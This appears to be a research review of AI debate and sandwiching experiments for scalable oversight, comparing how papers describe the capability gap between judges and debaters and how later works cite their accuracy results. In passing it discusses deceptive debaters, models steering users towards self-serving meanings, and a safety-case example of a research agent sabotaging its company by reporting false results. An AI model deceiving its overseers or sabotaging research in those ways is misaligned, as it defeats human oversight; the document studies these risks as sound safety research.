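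Bowman and colleagues' problem with feedback looks the most serious in the limitations sections, perhaps only because they were the most open about it. They were studying the sandwiching design itself, in which non-experts are supposed to manage without such feedback, so departing from that rule mattered more to their argument than it did in a comparison of debate with consultancy, where judges received the same feedback under both protocols.

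### Caveats that led to an experiment

In the one-round study, Parrish and colleagues write that the time limit makes the task "more artificial than we'd like". They then report that accuracy hardly changed across pilot tests of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

The tests are weaker evidence than they seem because all the pilot judges began with 60 seconds, and the researchers introduced the longer limits in later rounds, after the judges had practised and the writers had received feedback. Only comparisons within a round avoid this problem. According to the appendix, extra time helped most when workers had only the story and no excerpts or arguments. This would be expected if the time limit creates the gap, since a longer limit lets unaided readers catch up.

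The tests show that the exact number of seconds matters little within this range, but they can't show whether hurried people are a good stand-in for people who lack expertise, because everyone in the pilot was hurried.

Another caveat in the same discussion, that debate might need more than one turn, was specific enough to test. It led to the two-round study by Parrish and colleagues six months later, which again found no benefit, at least for people who could still skim the story.

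The researchers also considered whether the arguments failed to help because workers mistrusted them. Of the 91 workers who answered the survey, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them, and the rest gave other answers. The researchers call workers ignoring the arguments an unintended consequence of the experiment's design. But workers who mistrusted the arguments were about as accurate as those who used them, so mistrust probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

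A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted authors who claim success to list the conditions that might have been necessary for it. Khan and colleagues come closest to doing this. They say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, a condition they tested by removing the quotations. They expect other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also point out that a strong model may have knowledge that it can't back up with any source.

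Their caveat about honesty is vaguer. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, because theirs had been through RLHF, which makes models inclined to be honest. They observe elsewhere in the paper that RLHF leaves models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones. If so, the honest side may have won debates partly because its opponent was reluctant to lie, which gives some reason to expect judges to be less accurate when both sides are equally willing to deceive.

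Other teams designed their experiments to address a limit. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues included tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, which tested a limit that Khan and colleagues could only mention in their discussion. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledged, without testing them, two other limits of their study, which used no human judges and AI systems that were far from superhuman. Arnesen and colleagues measured how much of debate's advantage remains when the debaters can't reply to each other.

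Carro and colleagues discuss capability asymmetry, the difference in ability between debater and judge, in a separate section and an appendix. But readers can learn more about the gap from the judges' answers before the debate, which show how much each judge already knew.

Elasky and colleagues also found a way to predict when their own result would fail, by comparing how well the critic and the judge recognise correct solutions.

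### Headlines and caveats

Khan and colleagues state the limit of their gap in the abstract, where they say the judges lack the information needed to answer but are "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. In the same sentence, however, they call the judges "weaker models" and the debaters "stronger models", and in the introduction they say that weak judges can supervise strong debaters. In some of the experiments, the weak judge and the strong debaters were the same model, GPT-4-Turbo. A reader who takes "weaker" to mean less capable will think the paper shows more than it does.

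The introduction ends with the caveat that future models may surpass their overseers in ways other than having more information, then says that the paper gives evidence, in one domain, that debate enables oversight as models become more capable. The researchers varied the debaters' ability by using several models and by selecting the most convincing of several drafts. But GPT-4-Turbo judged the main tournament, and none of the debating models was clearly stronger than it. The evidence therefore shows what happens as debaters approach the judge's level, but not what happens when they pass it, which is what most readers care about.

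The limitations paragraph also leaves this open, saying that stronger models may in future differ in reasoning or some other skill. But the researchers had already tried a weaker judge in side experiments with Claude 2, reported in an appendix, and debate had not helped. They may not have wanted to give such small experiments much weight, but a sentence about them would have been more informative than the whole disclaimer because they were direct evidence about the direction of error.

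The mismatch between abstract and caveat is different in Michael and colleagues' paper. The abstract reports that honest debaters' mistakes contributed to 46% of the errors in human debates, and adds that such mistakes should disappear as debaters become more skilled. This suggests that debate will improve with more capable AI. The abstract doesn't mention that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. The researchers make that point in their error analysis, and their limitations list says that the present accuracy may depend on mistakes by dishonest debaters.

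The paper also describes the hidden text in two ways. Its limitations section calls it only a limited kind of gap. But in explaining why its experiment succeeded where that of Parrish and colleagues had failed, the paper says that hiding the story is closer to judging a debate between systems that know much more than the judge, and that this matters for drawing conclusions about highly capable AI. Both descriptions can be true, because a judge who can't see the text depends on the debaters more than one who can skim it, but still doesn't have to follow reasoning beyond their own ability. A reader who sees only one of these passages will misjudge how far the experiment's results apply.

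Another limit of that experiment appears outside the limitations list. The judges had to identify the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, so it helped to think about what the author had in mind and what mistakes question writers make. When a user asks a real system an ambiguous question, there is no such author to think about, so the debaters would have to find out what the user means. They could try to steer the user towards a meaning that suits them. The researchers say that anyone using debate with real users would need to test it for such manipulation.

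The main claim of Bowman and colleagues is much easier to reconcile with their limitations. They call their results an encouraging sign that researchers can study scalable oversight with present models, and say outright that the results don't justify relying on their technique for more capable systems. Most of the six limitations barely weaken a claim about whether research is possible. The number most likely to mislead readers is in the introduction, which says that people with the assistant did up to 36 points better than people without it. That figure compares pooled votes on the timed stories, where participants lacked time rather than expertise. On the exam questions, individuals did 18 points better with the assistant.

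In the titles of both their papers, Parrish and colleagues claim only that debate didn't help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In the conclusion of the two-round study, they add that debate might help with highly technical tasks. Even the claim about reading comprehension was too broad, because Michael and colleagues soon got good results on questions from the same dataset after hiding the story from the judge and changing several other features. Parrish and colleagues had warned readers about the subject of the questions, but the judge's access to the text probably mattered more.

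An appendix to the two-round study gives another possible reason for the null result. Some questions ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers can be partly right. The researchers suspected that these questions made the task especially unsuitable for debate. If so, the study may have underestimated how well debate works on questions with a clear answer, but this possibility doesn't appear in the conclusion.

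### Why a caveat may be short

How much a team writes about its study's limits depends partly on where it publishes, so a short caveat isn't always a sign of carelessness. The two studies by Parrish and colleagues are workshop papers with only a few pages of main text. Khan and colleagues published at a large machine learning conference and fitted their discussion, limitations and conclusion into a single section, with much of the detail in appendices. The papers led by Bowman, Michael and Burns have the longest lists of limitations, and they appeared as preprints, which have no page limit.

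Researchers also write for colleagues. Anyone who follows work on debate knows that a hidden story stands in for a real capability gap and doesn't need another explanation. Leaving it out works less well for people who read only the abstract or hear about the result secondhand, and words such as "expert" and "weaker" are most likely to confuse them. Michael and colleagues put "expert" in quotation marks in their abstract when describing the debaters who had read the story, which warns readers not to take the word literally.

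The main finding of Reedi and colleagues is that debating strategies selected for persuasion carry over to new questions better than strategies selected for truth. Because they compared the two under the same conditions, this narrow claim depends less on whether the judge resembles a human overseer than a claim that debate can supervise superhuman AI would. The resemblance does matter if someone cites the study to support that larger claim.

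A disclaimer can be the most honest thing to write when researchers have no evidence on whether a difference would raise or lower accuracy. A confident prediction would only look more informative. A long list of limitations can also mislead, because it gives small problems as much space as large ones. Bowman and colleagues list six limitations without ranking them, though two of these, the use of multiple-choice questions and the removal of two participants out of ten, are very different in kind.

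Some caveats are much easier to test than others. Michael and colleagues noted that their debates were not statistically independent, because several questions were about the same story and the group of participants changed over the months. They checked this in an appendix with data they already had. If some stories had been easier than others, judges' results should have varied less within a story than across the whole set. In human debates they did not, with a variance of 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall. To test a different kind of gap, they would have needed a new experiment, and this one had taken nearly a year.

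## How the description of the gap has changed since 2021

Since 2021, the way abstracts and introductions describe what the capability gap represents has changed a good deal, sometimes while the experiment stayed much the same. Many readers rely on these descriptions because they never reach the limitations section.

Cotra's 2021 proposal named the model rather than the gap. She avoided describing the work as aligning "superhuman AI" because readers would object that no such AI existed. But she wanted to keep the word "superhuman", since the work felt like practice for the eventual task mainly because it resembled that task. She considered "partially superhuman" and settled on "narrowly superhuman", but was open to a better term.

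The term refers to a real difference in ability. Cotra claimed that aligning such a model would be a small version of the long-term problem, in which a model is better than almost everyone at almost everything.

By late 2022, Bowman and colleagues were calling sandwiching a "research paradigm" for scalable oversight. Their abstract describes tasks on which specialists succeed but both unaided people and current AI systems fail. This can be reconciled with Cotra's description, in which the model is better than the non-experts, because Bowman and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it does by default. They call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as training it on some good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but does badly when simply asked. In sandwiching, the model has a skill that the non-experts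 lack but doesn't reliably use it.

Bowman et al. (2022) call the non-experts' situation "analogous" to the one people will face with more capable systems. In both, people have many tools and a capable but untrustworthy AI, but no straightforward way to be certain that a decision is right. They also say that they relaxed Cotra's design in two ways, by keeping the model fixed and by using an answer key instead of experts. They expected to remove both relaxations once it was clearer which techniques were promising.

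Later experimenters mostly relaxed the original sandwiching design further. In 2023, Michael and colleagues described their work as a variant of sandwiching in which human debaters stand in for a future AI. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues kept the answer key and also replaced the non-experts with weaker language models. They still called this a simplified form of sandwiching, although it involved neither the human non-experts nor the human experts of the original design.

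### Unreliable systems and unreliable experts

The two studies by Parrish and colleagues have a more immediate purpose. In the first, they ask how people could more reliably use question-answering systems that give believable but false answers. They compare the problem to courtrooms and political debates. They mention that technical writing is hard to check because it requires expertise, and that long documents are hard to check because they take too much time, and they choose long documents as a case study. In the follow-up, they hope to increase people's "justified trust" in systems based on language models.

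Under this description, the stand-in closely matches what it represents, since someone with 90 seconds and a long story is in much the same position as an office worker with a long contract and a chatbot. The same time limit is a much poorer imitation of humanity supervising a superhuman system. Only about a month after the second Parrish study, Bowman and colleagues used a five-minute limit on the same dataset to imitate that larger problem. Samuel Bowman was an author of all three papers.

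In 2023, Michael and colleagues combined the two themes, describing an "expertise gap" between judges and "unreliable experts", who have access to the truth but may not report it. They describe scalable oversight as checking information from systems "that know things we don't". Hiding a story from the judge fits this description well, but it fits much less well with the broader definition by Bowman and colleagues, which covers most of the skills a task requires.

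The role of the "expert" also changed. In sandwiching, experts are trusted to check the final result, whereas in the experiments by Michael and colleagues they are the people being supervised, and half of them argue for a wrong answer. A reader of both papers could easily misunderstand what it means for a judge to do as well as an expert.

In early 2024, Khan and colleagues asked whether "weaker" models can assess "stronger" ones. They explain in the introduction that they simulate this difference by giving only the debaters the text, which makes the debaters experts, "i.e. stronger", and the judges non-experts, "i.e. weaker".

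### The objection to a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues argued in the introduction to their 2024 paper that a gap in information alone is not enough. Most earlier experiments with debating language models had used a single reading task, in which the judge is "artificially" limited to short verified quotations. They found the results promising as first evidence, but thought that such a gap makes it hard to test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. Because superhuman systems would probably exceed people in many ways, they argued that an experiment's gap should ideally come from differences in several capabilities, "not only information asymmetry".

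The point about theory seems especially strong. In the original argument for debate, the judge faces a question with far too many arguments and replies to examine, and two good debaters lead the judge to the part that decides it. A judge who hasn't read a story often needs only a few sentences from it to answer a question about it. Debate can supply those sentences, but that doesn't show it could also guide a judge through a long and difficult chain of reasoning.

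The word "artificially" is less helpful, because using a small language model in place of a person is artificial too. A more useful distinction is that experimenters can close an information gap at any time by handing over the text, but they can't give a weak model the ability to follow a proof.

Kenton and colleagues still used a hidden text in three of their nine tasks, and described these tasks as modelling one specific kind of gap. Khan and colleagues had given practical reasons for hiding a text, including that a weaker model may be too poor at weighing arguments to serve as a judge. Kenton and colleagues didn't address these reasons, and their own results with Gemma 7B suggest that the concern about weaker judges was reasonable.

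Both papers call the parties "weak" and "strong", but the meaning changes from access to information in Khan and colleagues to model capability in Kenton and colleagues. Khan and colleagues count GPT-4-Turbo as weaker than another copy of itself if only the other copy has read the story. Kenton and colleagues treat a Gemini 1.5 Pro judge as equal in strength to Gemini 1.5 Pro debaters, whether or not the judge can see the text.

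Not everyone followed them. Arnesen and colleagues hid the story again later in 2024, and Reedi and colleagues did the same in 2025. Engels and colleagues described the gap as a difference in rating points.

### Two statements from 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for dealing with the misuse and misalignment of advanced AI, treats the gap as a research problem in its own right. It says "the core difficulty" is designing studies that simulate the gap between people and the superhuman systems they will supervise.

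They call the field "amplified oversight". Its goal is feedback as good as that of a person who understood all the AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. For this goal, they see some merit in hiding a text from the judge, because it gives the debaters definite reasons that the judge lacks without weakening the judge's reasoning. The drawback is that the future gap will probably also include differences in reasoning and persuasiveness.

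A weaker model as judge may capture more of those differences. But it may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are too noisy to train on, or its weaknesses may differ from those of people facing a superhuman system. The researchers mention one attempt, by David Rein in 2024, to use people who lacked a skill. Language models debated about code in front of judges with no coding experience, and the findings were mostly negative.

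The same researchers describe another difference that neither stand-in reproduces well. An AI may have good reasons that it can't put into words, because they come from statistical patterns in a large dataset or from concepts with no short description in ordinary language. In contrast, a debater with a story the judge can't see can usually support an answer by quoting a few lines from it.

This document is not independent support for Kenton and colleagues' objection, because they also worked at Google DeepMind and its description of the earlier experiments repeats their phrase about the "artificially limited" judge almost word for word. It goes further than they did by also criticising the use of weaker models, their own main alternative.

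In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) asked what debate would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest.

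The case depends on four claims. Training must have taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. Playing well must mean that the agent is right most of the time. Its error rate must stay low during use, which continued training is meant to ensure. The setting must be safe enough that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Little of the evidence for these claims comes from the debate experiments. Buhl and colleagues write that debate has improved accuracy when the debaters have more information than the judge (citing Michael et al., Khan et al. and Arnesen et al.), but that the benefit has not so far carried over to experiments where this advantage is smaller or absent. They call the data on debate's practical effectiveness limited, partly because most of the experiments used QuALITY and simple forms of debate.

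They therefore rely mainly on theory, including proofs that do not exist yet. They also need evidence that human judges don't make too many systematic mistakes, and suggest trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where someone can check the verdicts. They warn that good results there might not carry over to subjects where nobody can check them. The 84% and 88% from the earlier experiments would not provide the missing evidence either, since those judges lacked facts from a story and had little difficult reasoning to do.

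Buhl and colleagues also assume a smaller gap by considering a "slightly superhuman" system and excluding extremely superhuman ones. Even so, they conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Wording in 2026

Most of the 2026 debate experiments continue the move away from hidden texts. Elasky, Wells and their colleagues instead had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions, as did Kenton and colleagues in their later training study.

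Carro and colleagues make the change explicit. They say they don't create a gap by giving the debaters privileged access, and they cite Kenton and colleagues in favour of a broader capability gap, which they think should include persuasion. Their terms are also easier to follow than those used in 2024. "Weaker" refers to less capable models, and "non-experts" are people who don't know the subject.

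In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc instead assume a gap between a language model with unlimited computing power and a person who gets tired and has limited time, attention and expertise. This assumption is useful in a proof because a guarantee that holds against an unlimited liar also holds against any real one. They don't try to measure the gap, and their simulations used language models in both roles. Their person is an ordinary user deciding whether to accept an answer, so the paper's purpose is closer to that of the Parrish studies than to that of most work on superhuman systems.

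### What happens to the 84% and the 88%

Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues say in their abstracts that the judge lacks the text, two sentences before they give the accuracy. Anyone who copies only the sentence with the number will leave this condition out.

The table compares how seven later works describe one or both experiments. The works are a convenience sample of debate papers and research overviews, including *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an earlier edition of the 2026 document with almost the same name. The sample shows that some writers keep the condition and others drop it, but not how common either practice is.

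| Later work | Experiment cited | Does it mention that the text was hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Michael | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Both | Yes, in the introduction |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Both | Yes, but applies it too widely |
| Buhl and colleagues | Both | Yes, as greater access to information |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Michael | No |
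| Carro and colleagues | Both | Yes |
| *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | Both | No |

None of the seven repeats the 84% or 88% figure when describing the experiments. They report only that debate helped or that it beat consultancy. This avoids false precision but makes the result sound more general than it was.

The Singapore Consensus cites Michael and colleagues for the idea of having capable systems debate, but doesn't mention that the judges in their experiment lacked only a text. Readers therefore miss the specific reason to doubt that the method scales. The omission is fairly harmless, because the Singapore Consensus makes no claim about accuracy and warns that such methods might not scale to superhuman systems.

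Zhang, Foster and Sedoc write, citing Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues, that judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. They don't mention the condition that the text is hidden from the judge. Their claim is defensible for language models, because Kenton and colleagues found the same advantage without a hidden text. But the two cited experiments with human judges both hid the story. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc add that human consultants often misled judges by obscuring evidence, which is much easier when the judge can't look it up.

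A paper can also state the condition incorrectly. The Google DeepMind researchers say that the judge in the early QuALITY experiments saw only short quotations supplied by a language model. But they include the Parrish studies in this group, where the debaters were people and the judges could look at the whole story for a limited time. A reader would conclude that debate had both failed and succeeded with the text hidden, when the failures came from experiments that didn't hide it. Buhl and colleagues avoid this error by distinguishing "less" information asymmetry from none.

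Carro and colleagues describe the hidden text correctly in their review of earlier work, but in their methods section they write that the debaters in those experiments had privileged access to "ground-truth answers". In fact, the debaters had the story, from which they could work out the answer. The difference matters because debaters with only an answer key would have had nothing to quote.

### Why the description changed

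The best-documented explanation for the change is the move from human judges to weaker models. Kenton and colleagues say they used models to reduce cost and work faster. When the judge is a model, it is natural to describe the gap as one between weak and strong models, though this link is an inference.

Some evidence suggests that the description of the gap changed because models improved. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues said that oversight was hard to study because no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. By 2025, the Google DeepMind researchers could point to outputs that non-experts, people short of time and sometimes even experts found hard to understand, and they saw this as an opportunity for experiments. But none of these researchers says that better models led them to describe the gap differently. The objection to hidden texts also rests on what future systems will be like,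 so researchers could have raised it in 2022 with the models they had then.

Unfavorable results clearly influenced Buhl and colleagues, who cite findings from Kenton and colleagues and from Parrish and colleagues when they describe the limits of what debate has achieved. It is less clear that such results prompted Kenton and colleagues' own objection. They knew that Khan and colleagues had found no benefit on tasks without a hidden text, but discounted this because they believed the judge and debaters had been the same model. They overlooked the side experiment with Claude 2. In their introduction, they base the objection on theory and on expectations about superhuman systems, and don't mention those failures.

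New authors may also have contributed to the change, though this is conjecture. Bowman co-wrote all five of the experimental papers from 2022 to early 2024, and none of the 11 people who wrote the 2024 paper with the objection had worked on any of them. But the earlier group was also changing its own descriptions. Michael and colleagues, including Rein, who tested debates about code in 2024, had already listed the hidden text as a limit in 2023.

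The Parrish studies and the paper by Bowman and colleagues describe similar time limits very differently within a single year, perhaps because they were written for different audiences. Reviewers may also have asked for clearer wording, since several of these papers appeared at conferences or workshops. Both explanations are conjecture, but a simple way to test the second would be to compare each paper's first preprint with its published version and read any public reviews.
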